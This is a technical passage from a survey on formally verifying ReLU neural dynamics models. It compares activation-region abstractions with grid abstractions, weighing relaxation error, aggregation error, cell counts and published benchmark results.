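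The choice of ReLUs matters too. In a separate test on the three-scroll system, with gradual replacement but without the additional training terms, about 80% of the program's selections succeeded, compared with 21% when the same number of ReLUs came from outside its selections. Tamura and Tanaka also trained networks to store two or three bits set by input pulses. Reduction raised the success rate from 48% to 92% for two bits and from 29% to 78% for three. The input enters these networks as an added term Cu, so the regions stay in the state space.

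The success criterion sets no limit on prediction error. The reduced networks are generally more accurate than small networks trained directly and less accurate than the large ones they come from. The criterion can be weak, since the Dadras networks can have the right number of fixed points but most of them in the wrong place.

A proof about a reduced network applies to the model in use only if the reduced network has replaced the large one, because nothing bounds the difference between the two.

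### Making the transition graphs sound

Both groups draw graphs of the transitions between regions, but these graphs contain only transitions that occurred in simulation. Brenner and colleagues define an edge from one region to another if the image of the first, restricted to the attractor, intersects the second. The attractor is the set on which trajectories eventually settle. In practice, they simulate one trajectory of 100,000 steps, discard the first 1,000, and record the transitions in the rest. The graph may miss rare transitions, and it omits every region the trajectory never visits. A three-scroll model with three ReLUs has eight regions, but its graph shows only five. These graphs are therefore not sound, although they serve their purpose of explaining the dynamics.

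To build a sound graph for a model with P ReLUs, a verifier has to include all 2^P regions and use a linear program to test every ordered pair for an edge. That takes 64 programs for three ReLUs and about a million for ten, each with M variables. The verifier also has to start from the final weights, because retraining can change the transitions. In three of Tamura and Tanaka's examples, the merged graph had connections that did not appear in the simulated trajectories of the retrained network.

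Over the whole state space, however, the exact graph would usually be useless. The next values of the P ReLU coordinates depend partly on the M − P linear coordinates, which can be any numbers. If M is at least 2P and the weights are in general position, the linear coordinates can be chosen to give the ReLU coordinates any combination of signs at the next step, so every region has an edge to every region. The Lorenz network, with M = 20 and P = 2, is such a case. Its published graph has fewer edges because trajectories on the attractor reach only certain combinations of coordinates.

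The verifier therefore needs a bounded set B that contains all the initial states and that no trajectory leaves. If B is a polytope, checking this takes one linear program for each face of B and each region. The edge tests then consider only states in B. The initial states are easy to handle because the network computes the hidden coordinates from the observed ones with a trained matrix, so a polytope of initial observations gives a polytope of initial states. Finding a good B is harder, because many of the extra edges remain if B is much larger than the set the trajectories occupy. The pendulum's invariant set took ten hours to compute in two dimensions, and the state here has 20 dimensions.

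Having few regions can also cause large aggregation error. In the Rössler graph, each region has an edge to itself and to the other, so the graph allows every sequence of the two regions. To prove anything about the order in which trajectories visit them, a verifier would have to split the regions, which could make the number of cells grow exponentially.

Brenner and colleagues prove that a trajectory converges to a fixed point exactly when it eventually stays in one region, assuming that trajectories stay bounded and that no region's matrix has an eigenvalue of magnitude exactly 1. Once a trajectory stays in one region, only one affine map applies, and a bounded trajectory of that map must converge. The theorem applies to real trajectories, not to paths in the graph, which may be spurious.

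*Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for the velocity of the state instead of the next state. The regions are the same, and within each one the trajectory has an explicit formula until it crosses a boundary. This makes the model a hybrid automaton with the regions as its nodes, called modes.

### A small network with a certified error

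*Neural Abstractions* also produces a hybrid automaton, but it keeps the original model in use and uses a small ReLU network N only for the proof. The original model is a differential equation dx/dt = f(x) with a known formula on a bounded domain. The method trains N to approximate f at sampled states. dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, then searches the entire domain for a state where f(x) and N(x) differ by more than a chosen ε. If it finds one, training resumes with more samples near that state. If it proves that none exists, ε is a certified error bound.

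The abstract model is

dx/dt = N(x) + d,

where the disturbance d can be any vector of length at most ε and can change at every moment. Every trajectory of f is also a trajectory of this model, because d can always equal f(x) − N(x). The abstract model is therefore sound.

Each activation region of N becomes a mode with the dynamics dx/dt = Ax + b + d. The automaton allows a switch between any two regions that share at least a corner, which may add unnecessary switches but omits no real ones. The reachability program SpaceEx then computes a set containing all the states that trajectories can reach within a time limit, here between 1 and 2 time units. The proof covers only this period, unlike a proof on a finite graph.

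Six test systems gave the following results. Flow* is an established program that works on the original formula, with polynomial approximations of high order:

| System | Variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Modes | Total time | Time to certify ε | Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 12 | 6 | 49 s | 0.001 s | no result |
| Jet engine | 2 | 10, 16 | 8 | 215 s | 194 s | 1.3 s |
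| Exponential | 2 | 14, 14 | 12 | 308 s | 278 s | no result |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 19 s | 0.5 s | no result |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | 12, 10 | 32 | 59 s | 15 s | no result |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 29 | 219 s | 177 s | 62 s |

Flow* is much faster on the jet engine and the steam governor. On the exponential system, its error grows too large before the time limit. Flow* needs derivatives, which is a problem for the two non-Lipschitz systems because they contain roots such as √x, whose slope is infinite at zero. The proof for the abstract model needs only the bound ε, so it still works for these functions.

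With so few modes, SpaceEx needed less than six seconds on every system. On the slower systems, certifying ε took most of the total time. The mode count still matters because programs for hybrid automata rarely handle more than about a hundred modes, according to *Neural Abstractions*.

The supplement to *Neural Abstractions* compares the networks' certified errors with those of a regular mesh of triangles, or their equivalents in other dimensions, with one affine map in each. For the jet engine, networks with an average of nine regions had an average certified error of 0.11, while a mesh of eight triangles had an error bound of 1.33. For the steam governor, the errors were 0.18 with 236 network regions and 0.89 with 192 mesh cells. Training places the boundaries where the function bends, so a given number of regions approximates it more closely. Some of the gap may arise because the mesh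 bound is calculated from a worst-case limit on the function's second derivatives.

The network's advantage over the mesh shrinks as the number of cells rises. For the jet engine, going from nine regions to 61 only halves the network's error, to 0.058. Quadrupling the number of mesh triangles cuts the mesh's error bound to a quarter, and 128 triangles give a bound of 0.083. At that rate, 512 triangles would give about 0.02, lower than any of the networks reached, although SpaceEx probably could not handle that many.

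A verifier could use the same idea for a large neural dynamics model f that predicts the next state. The difference f(x) − N(x) is itself a ReLU network, so an existing network verifier can bound it over the domain without listing all the regions of f. If every coordinate of the difference is at most ε in absolute value, then f(x) = N(x) + w, where w is an error within the same bound. The regions of N can then serve as cells. A proof that allows for every such w would apply to f, so the large network could stay in use. Tamura and Tanaka's reduced networks could be linked to the original ones in this way, since both have the same 20 coordinates.

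This approach reintroduces relaxation error, which exact cells were meant to remove. Suppose N is x → 0.9x near a fixed point at zero. With an error of up to ε at every step, the verifier can only prove that trajectories end up within 10ε of zero, because at that distance the error can cancel the inward step of 0.1 × 10ε = ε. The verifier can't prove that they converge to a single point, even if the original model's trajectories do. Certifying ε may also be slow for a large network with many state variables.

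### Two-level lattice networks

An architecture can also limit the number of regions without limiting the number of neurons. Ferlez and Shoukry use two-level lattice networks, mainly for controllers. Each output starts from N affine functions of the state, ℓ₁ to ℓ_N. The network takes the minimum in each of several groups of these functions, and then the maximum of those minima. ReLUs can compute both operations, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). The six-neuron example is such a network. Its first output, max(−x₂, min(0, −x₁)), uses three affine functions in two groups, {−x₂} and {0, −x₁}.

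Wherever the N functions have the same order by size, the formula selects the same one. The order can change only where two functions are equal, which happens on at most N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes. These hyperplanes divide the state space into at most R(N(N − 1)/2, n) pieces, and the output is affine on each piece, however many groups there are. With ten functions and a two-dimensional state, there are at most 45 lines and 1,036 pieces. A dynamics model with two such outputs has up to 90 lines and 4,096 pieces. The limit therefore rises quickly with the number of outputs, and it still has the state dimension in the exponent.

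Some questions can be answered without the pieces. The output exceeds a threshold c exactly when every function in at least one group exceeds c, which can be tested with one linear program per group. In the six-neuron example, one group contains the constant 0, which never exceeds 3, so the next x₁ exceeds 3 exactly when −x₂ > 3, that is, when x₂ < −3. Testing whether the output can fall below a threshold is harder, because at least one function in every group must be below it, and the verifier may have to try many combinations of functions, one from each group.

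If the engineer trains the model in this form, the verified network is the one in use. However, the engineer has to fix N before training, and too small an N limits how well the model can fit. Any continuous piecewise affine function can be written exactly as a two-level lattice, but converting an existing network requires its affine maps and where each applies. The verifier would have to list the regions first, which the architecture was meant to avoid.

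### Merging regions with similar maps

When a verifier does have a complete list, it can merge neighbouring regions whose maps are only approximately equal. Take the model

f(x) = 0.5x + 0.02·ReLU(x − 0.5)

on [0, 1]. Its slope is 0.5 up to x = 0.5 and 0.52 beyond. The single map 0.51x − 0.0025 differs from f by at most 0.0025 anywhere on the interval, so the verifier can use one cell with the dynamics 0.51x − 0.0025 + w, where w lies between −0.0025 and 0.0025.

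The verifier chooses one affine map for each group of regions and finds the largest error in every coordinate. The error is affine on each original region, so in n dimensions this takes 2n linear programs per region. If the group is not convex, the verifier can keep it as a union of polytopes or use its convex hull, which may add edges to the graph. The original network stays in use, and the proof applies to it. Merging reduces the work of building and refining the graph, but the verifier still has to list every region first.

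*REALM* trains a second network with one wide hidden layer to imitate a deep one, groups the second network's activation patterns by similarity, and fits a linear model to the data in each group. This avoids listing the deep network's regions. The tests used tables and images, not dynamics. Replacing the second network with the grouped linear models raised the typical error in predicting hourly bike rentals from about 90 rentals to 142, and raised the error for Californian house prices by 16% with 150 groups. In tests with 5 to 200 groups, the error for bike rentals was lowest with ten, probably because having more groups left too little data in each.

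These results come from held-out data, so they do not bound the error at every state. The number of affine maps can also remain large. Each prediction is a weighted average of the linear models, with weights that depend on the activation pattern, so for numerical predictions every activation region of the second network can still have its own map. Using only the linear model with the largest weight would limit the number of maps to the number of groups. Even then, similar patterns do not guarantee similar maps, because one neuron with large weights can change the map considerably. Grouping neighbouring regions by how closely their maps agree would make more sense for verification.

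## Activation regions compared with grids

The argument for using activation regions as cells rests on four claims. First, relaxation error makes grid abstractions perform poorly, and cells with a single affine map avoid it. Second, there are few enough regions for a verifier to process. Third, each region takes little computation, because it is a polytope with one affine map. Fourth, the boundaries between regions lie where the dynamics change, so they divide the state space where it needs dividing. Published results on grids and some simple estimates show how far each claim holds.

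### How much of a grid's error comes from relaxation

Linear systems offer a test because a verifier doesn't need to relax anything in them. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) reports grid abstractions for ten benchmarks with random noise at every step. Because of the noise, each edge of the graph has lower and upper bounds on its transition probability. The result for each cell is a range for the probability that a trajectory starting there satisfies the required property.

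One benchmark is a building's climate control system, whose four state variables should stay within a safe range for ten steps. For a fixed control input, the next state is an affine function of the current one, apart from the noise. Yet with 1,225 boxes, the lower and upper bounds on the probability of staying safe differ by 0.73 on average. This gap arises because the graph doesn't record where in a box the state lies and because the method bounds each coordinate separately, and none of it is relaxation error. Smaller boxes reduce the gap, just as splitting affine cells reduces their aggregation error.

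A neural dynamics model adds relaxation error to a grid abstraction, but a complete verifier can remove that error while keeping the boxes. A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, always determines whether some input in one set leads to an output in another. For two boxes P and Q, the graph needs an edge from P to Q exactly when the answer is yes. This is harder to determine than solving a single linear program, because P may contain parts of several activation regions. But the verifier only has to consider the regions inside one box at a time, and it can skip every pair of boxes that a quick bound rules out.

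In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) verify an aeroplane that steers itself along a runway using a camera. One network generates the camera image for a given position and heading, and another uses the image to steer. They divide the positions and headings into 16,384 boxes. For each box, they compute the smallest and largest steering command to within 0.0001 by repeatedly splitting the box and bounding the command on each part, which leaves almost no relaxation error in the command. They then compute the next position and heading separately from known formulas, which reintroduces some overestimation.

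Exact edges are therefore not unique to activation regions. With activation regions, each exact edge takes one linear program to compute, after the verifier has listed all the regions.

### A rule of thumb for the number of cells

A grid with m divisions per axis has m^n boxes, and a network with N neurons has very roughly N^n/n! regions. The two numbers are equal when

m = N/(n!)^(1/n).

This is only an estimate, because N^n/n! is itself a heuristic for random weights and covers the whole state space. For 40 neurons, it gives 28 divisions per axis in the plane, 18 in four dimensions and 13 in six. For 100 neurons in six dimensions, it gives 33, which means about 1.4 billion grid cells and as many activation regions. A grid has fewer cells than the activation partition if the property needs fewer divisions per axis than the estimate, and more if it needs more.

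Complete lists of regions allow a check. The last column of the table gives the regular grid with about as many boxes as the network has regions:

| Network | Dimensions | Neurons | Estimated divisions per axis | Regions found | Equivalent divisions per axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol model | 2 | 40 | 28 | 248 | 16 |
| Van der Pol model, ten steps | 2 | 400 | 283 | 33,946 | 184 |
| Classifier, four layers of 16 | 4 | 64 | 29 | about 620,000 | 28 |
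| Classifier, four layers of 16 | 5 | 64 | 25 | about 5 million | 22 |

An error in the region count has less effect on m, the number of divisions per axis, because m is the nth root of the count. The 217 regions of Vincent and Schwager's three-dimensional pendulum model correspond to a grid with six divisions per axis. Such a coarse grid would probably not prove much, so here the activation regions are a starting point that takes little computation. The 93,298 regions of their taxiing aeroplane model correspond to 305 divisions per axis, which is a high resolution for most purposes.

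We can use the same quantities to estimate how quickly relaxation error disappears as a grid is refined. Each box is a copy of the domain with sides 1/m as long. A random hyperplane that meets the domain has a 1/m chance of crossing a particular box, in any number of dimensions. With N neurons, about N/m boundaries cross each box on average. For 40 neurons and 28 divisions, that is 1.4 boundaries per box, and roughly three quarters of the boxes contain at least one. With 400 divisions, only about a tenth of the boxes do. No neuron switches in the rest, so the network is affine there.

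The excess in the remaining boxes also shrinks, as a small network from Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, illustrates. For x and y between 0 and 1, the network

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x)

outputs the larger of x and y. The first neuron is always on, and the second switches along the diagonal y = x. On a grid with m divisions per axis, the diagonal runs through m of the m² boxes. Linear relaxation is exact in all the others. In a box on the diagonal, its upper limit exceeds the true maximum by half the width of the box, 1/(2m). The average excess over all boxes is therefore 1/(2m²), or 0.005 for ten divisions and 0.00005 for 100.

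With m divisions, the output varies by 1/m within each box. This variation is the aggregation error, the uncertainty that comes from discarding the position within the box. Going from ten to 100 divisions reduces the aggregation error by a factor of ten and the average relaxation error by a factor of 100, so most of the error left on a fine grid is aggregation error, which activation regions also have. This holds for linear relaxation but not for interval propagation, which stays loose even in boxes that contain no activation boundary.

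In many dimensions, however, such a grid has too many boxes to be practical. With ten divisions per neuron along each axis, a network of 40 neurons needs 160,000 boxes in two dimensions but about 4 × 10^15 in six. Relaxation error therefore remains a serious problem for large networks with many state variables, whose activation regions are also too numerous to list.

### What grids have achieved on neural dynamics models

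The grids that people have used for neural dynamics models are much coarser than the activation regions of the same networks would be. The estimates in the last column are N^n/n! for a single network:

| Model | State variables | Hidden layers | Boxes | Estimated regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 2 | One of 20 | 28 and 27 | 200 |
| Nonlinear test system | 2 | Three of 20 | about 1,500 | 1,800 |
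| Car overtaking an obstacle | 3 | Four of 50 | about 10,000 | 1.3 million |
| Larger test system | 5 | Five of 100 | about 15,000 | 260 billion |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Two of 256 | 192,000 | 2.9 billion |

For their handwriting models, Yang and colleagues place the boxes according to recorded data. Their program repeatedly halves the box with the longest side. It keeps a cut only if the sampled states divide fairly evenly between the two halves, as measured by the increase in entropy. Parts of the domain with few samples therefore keep large boxes.

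The next three models come from Adams and colleagues. Their method also works with smooth activation functions, so the region estimates apply only if the networks use ReLUs. Each system can switch between several actions, such as different steering controllers, and each action has its own network. The graph needs one set of cells for all the actions, so with activation regions the verifier would have to overlay the boundaries of every network. The four networks of the two-dimensional system have 240 neurons in total, which raises the estimate from 1,800 cells to 28,800. Boxes don't depend on the networks, so extra actions add edges to the graph but no cells.

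On an ordinary laptop, the two-dimensional example took 65 seconds, the car 36 minutes and the five-dimensional system two hours. The method divided the five-dimensional domain into 15,000 boxes, or about seven divisions per axis, so by the estimate above about 70 boundaries cross a typical box. The loose images evidently did not prevent a useful answer, since the method chose actions that almost guarantee success from a large part of the domain and showed that success is almost impossible from another part.

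The results are less encouraging for the cart and pole model in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, where the goal is to keep the system within its domain for ten steps. The guaranteed probability of success averages only 0.004, and the upper limit averages 0.76 higher. The boxes are coarse, each spanning 3.4 radians per second of angular speed. With about 21 divisions per axis and 512 neurons, some 24 boundaries cross a typical box, so relaxation error may contribute substantially to this gap, but the published figures do not separate it from aggregation error. Listing 2.9 billion regions is unrealistic, but a complete verifier could at least tighten the edges between the existing boxes.

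None of these groups abstracted the same neural dynamics model both with a grid and by activation regions, so their results don't allow a direct comparison. The closest comparison comes from two studies, by Katz and colleagues and by Vincent and Schwager, of an aeroplane that taxis at 5 metres per second and steers by images from the same flight simulator. Katz and colleagues' grid covers positions up to 11 metres from the centreline and heading errors up to 30 degrees. Vincent and Schwager's smaller domain would contain about 3,700 of the grid's boxes, but their network has 93,298 activation regions there, about 25 times as many.

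The grid was enough to prove that an aeroplane starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading error below 10 degrees, reaches a small area near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. It was also enough to identify the states from which the aeroplane can't leave the runway. Vincent and Schwager used activation regions for a finer analysis, finding which states converge to each of two stable fixed points. They use a learned model of the motion and one image per state, whereas Katz and colleagues use known formulas for the motion and allow for a range of possible images at each position. The comparison suggests that a grid needs far fewer cells for an ordinary safety property, but it does not prove this for any single model.

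### The cost of handling one cell

A region is defined by one inequality per neuron, while a box in n dimensions has only 2n. But most of a region's inequalities are redundant, and removing the redundant ones leaves a typical region with no more faces than a box.

Pruning takes time, however. Vincent and Schwager's 44 hours for the taxiing aeroplane average 1.7 seconds per region, whereas the cart and pole program built its whole abstraction in 236 seconds, or 0.6 milliseconds for each combination of box and action. The aeroplane's network is probably larger, and the cart and pole calculation ran on 12 processor cores, but these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of nearly 3,000. Bounding the image of a box takes one pass through the network and no linear programs.

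Boxes also make the edges easier to store. If the verifier encloses the image of a box in another box, the successors are all the grid boxes within a range on each axis, so it can record them with 2n numbers, however many there are. The successors of an activation region have no such order, so the verifier has to list each one.

For models with noise, the saving is larger. If the noise in each coordinate is independent, the probability of moving into a box is the product of one probability per axis. *Scalable control synthesis* therefore stores limits for each axis instead of each pair of boxes. For a linear system with seven state variables and about two million boxes, this takes 2.3 gigabytes instead of the roughly 70 terabytes needed for a full table of pairs. For the cart and pole, it built the abstraction about 180 times as fast as Adams and colleagues' earlier method, but the later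 search for the best actions took 551 seconds instead of 4.

This factoring requires a regular grid, so it stops working if the verifier refines only some of the boxes, and it would not work for activation regions. The probability that Gaussian noise lands in a general polytope also usually has no simple formula. Adams and colleagues choose cells that become boxes after a change of coordinates that makes the noise independent across coordinates, so the probability is a product of standard functions.

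### Whether boundaries fall where the dynamics change

By definition, the affine map can change only at a boundary between regions. In a network with one hidden layer, crossing the boundary of a single neuron changes the matrix A by vwᵀ, where w contains the neuron's incoming weights and v its outgoing weights. If these weights are small, the maps on the two sides are almost the same.

In a model of a smooth system, the changes at the boundaries should be small. Suppose a network with 40 neurons approximates sin θ over a full turn, as a pendulum model might. The slope of the sine rises from −1 to 1 and falls back to −1, a total change of 4. The average change at each of the 40 boundaries is therefore 0.1.

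Ignoring such a boundary adds little relaxation error. If the slope changes by δ in the middle of a cell of width h, the best single affine map is wrong by at most δh/8, which for δ = 0.1 is just over 1% of the cell's width. Aggregation error, the uncertainty from recording only which cell contains the state, is as large as the whole cell. Cutting along this boundary therefore helps mainly by making the cells smaller, and a cut elsewhere might have reduced the aggregation error more.

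The boundaries matter more when the system has sharp changes, for instance when a robot's foot hits the ground. A well-trained network should then have some boundaries near the contact where its slope changes a lot. A grid would need small boxes there to approximate the same bend. But most networks also have many other boundaries, and a plain list of regions does not show which boundaries have the large slope changes.

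The property to be proved is often a better guide to where small cells are needed. Adams and colleagues start with a coarse grid aligned with the obstacle and the goal. In each round, they score every box by multiplying the gap between the lower and upper limits of its result by the total uncertainty in the probabilities of moving into it. They then halve the boxes with the highest scores, cutting each one across the direction that the linear bounds on the network stretch most, since this should tighten the enclosure of the image.

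For the car, this produced small boxes around the corners of the obstacle and left large ones where the outcome was already clear. A uniform grid of the smallest boxes would have had about five times as many cells. With activation regions, the verifier can subdivide near the obstacle, but it can reduce the number of regions elsewhere only by merging them.

### Cutting boxes along neurons where bounds are loose

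A verifier can combine boxes with activation boundaries. It can start with boxes and bound the image of each by linear relaxation. If a box has no unstable neurons, the relaxation is exact, and the only error comes from enclosing the image. If a box has unstable neurons but its extra edges do not affect the property, the verifier can leave it whole. It cuts each remaining box along the boundary of an unstable neuron and bounds the image of each part.

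The verifier can use the parts only to compute the image of the original box, which makes the edges tighter and keeps the number of nodes the same. Turning the parts into separate cells also reduces aggregation error, but it adds nodes.

Hjort and Rezine developed such cuts for checking a network's output over a box of inputs. For a neuron in the first layer, the boundary within the box is a hyperplane, and one cut makes the neuron stable on both sides. A neuron in a later layer has a bent boundary, so their program, DCut, uses two affine functions that bound the neuron's input from below and above. The neuron is certainly on where the lower function is positive and certainly off where the upper function is negative. A strip may remain in between where neither holds, so one cut can produce up to three parts. The program then changes coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut,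 and bounds each part in both the old and new coordinates.

Their small network shows why the direction of a cut can matter. Suppose we want to prove that its output, the larger of x and y, never exceeds 1 on the unit square. Halving boxes along the axes never completes the proof, because linear relaxation gives an upper limit of 1 + h/2 on the box at the corner (1, 1), where h is the box's width. A single cut along y = x completes it, because the output is y on one side and x on the other. The limit of 1 is deliberately tight. With a limit of 1.01, boxes of width 0.02 along the diagonal would be small enough.

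Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, a program that cuts only along the axes, on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 94% of cases. In one case it needed 17,532 instead of 621,592, and in another 64 instead of 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 12% of cases, because it solves linear programs to find the limits of each part. Most DCut runs took less than 10 seconds, so there was often little time to save.

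These networks do not predict a next state, so the results apply only indirectly to finite abstractions. Building a graph requires many checks on small boxes, and a quick bound settles most of them. The extra linear programs would slow those checks down for no benefit. Cuts along neurons should help mainly in the few boxes where halving along the axes several times has not removed an important edge.

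### What the exactness refers to

The edges of activation regions are exact for the network evaluated in real arithmetic. A computer running the network follows them only approximately, and their exactness does not by itself imply anything about the physical system.

Vincent and Schwager compare their van der Pol model with the true oscillator visually and do not bound the error. For the taxiing aeroplane, Katz and colleagues measured how far each of their 10,000 training images was from the nearest image their generator can produce. They also excluded the extremes of the generator's random inputs, where it often produced unrealistic images. Their proof covers only the images that the generator can produce from the remaining inputs, and a real camera may record others. Dividing the network's state space exactly would not remove this limitation.

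If the model's one-step error has a known bound ε, the verifier can extend the proof to the system by enlarging every image by ε in each direction. This makes it less valuable to compute the original image exactly. An interval of length s, placed at random on cells of width w, meets s/w + 1 cells on average. If the images in a two-dimensional grid are as large as the cells, an exact image meets 2 × 2 = 4 cells on average. If relaxation adds 5% of the cell width on each side, the number rises to 4.41, or 10% more edges. If the model error is one cell width in each direction, the number of edges quadruples. With this enlargement, the exact image meets 4 × 4 = 16 cells on average and the relaxed one 16.8, which is only 5% more.

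The same reasoning applies to individual boundaries. If a boundary changes the predicted state by less than ε everywhere in a cell, there is no way to tell whether the bend is in the system or only in the network. Random noise also makes small changes in the predicted state matter less. In Adams and colleagues' two-dimensional example, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.45 in each coordinate and the boxes are about 0.1 wide on average, so shifting the predicted state by a few thousandths barely changes the probability of landing in a given box.

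Rounding is a much smaller source of error. Networks often run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, and two computers that add the same numbers in different orders can get slightly different results. Near a boundary, rounding can wrongly turn a neuron on or off, but the effect on the output is small because the network is continuous. The verifier can add a bound on the total rounding error to ε. Interval and linear bounds can also account for the verifier's own rounding if it rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Computing exact regions takes more care, because a solver that rounds can miss thin ones.

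Even a tiny error can invalidate a proof whose cells fit the exact dynamics too closely. For example, no trajectory of the tent map with slopes 1.5 and −1.5 visits L = [0, 0.5], R = (0.5, 1], L and L in turn. Cutting L at 1/3 and R at 7/9 was enough to exclude this path. But the map sends 7/9 to exactly 1/3 and 1/3 to exactly 1/2, so any error, including a rounding error, adds edges between cells that allow the path again.

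Moving the cuts slightly solves the problem. Let the cells be [0, 0.34], (0.34, 0.5], (0.5, 0.77) and [0.77, 1], with an error of at most 0.004. A trajectory that enters R from L lands below 0.754, and so in (0.5, 0.77). From there the next state is at least 0.341, so if it lies in L, it lies in (0.34, 0.5]. Every state in that cell moves to at least 0.506, which is in R. The path is therefore impossible for the system as well as for the model. A regular grid of 50 intervals also excludes this path under the same error, and it doesn't require working out where to put the cuts.
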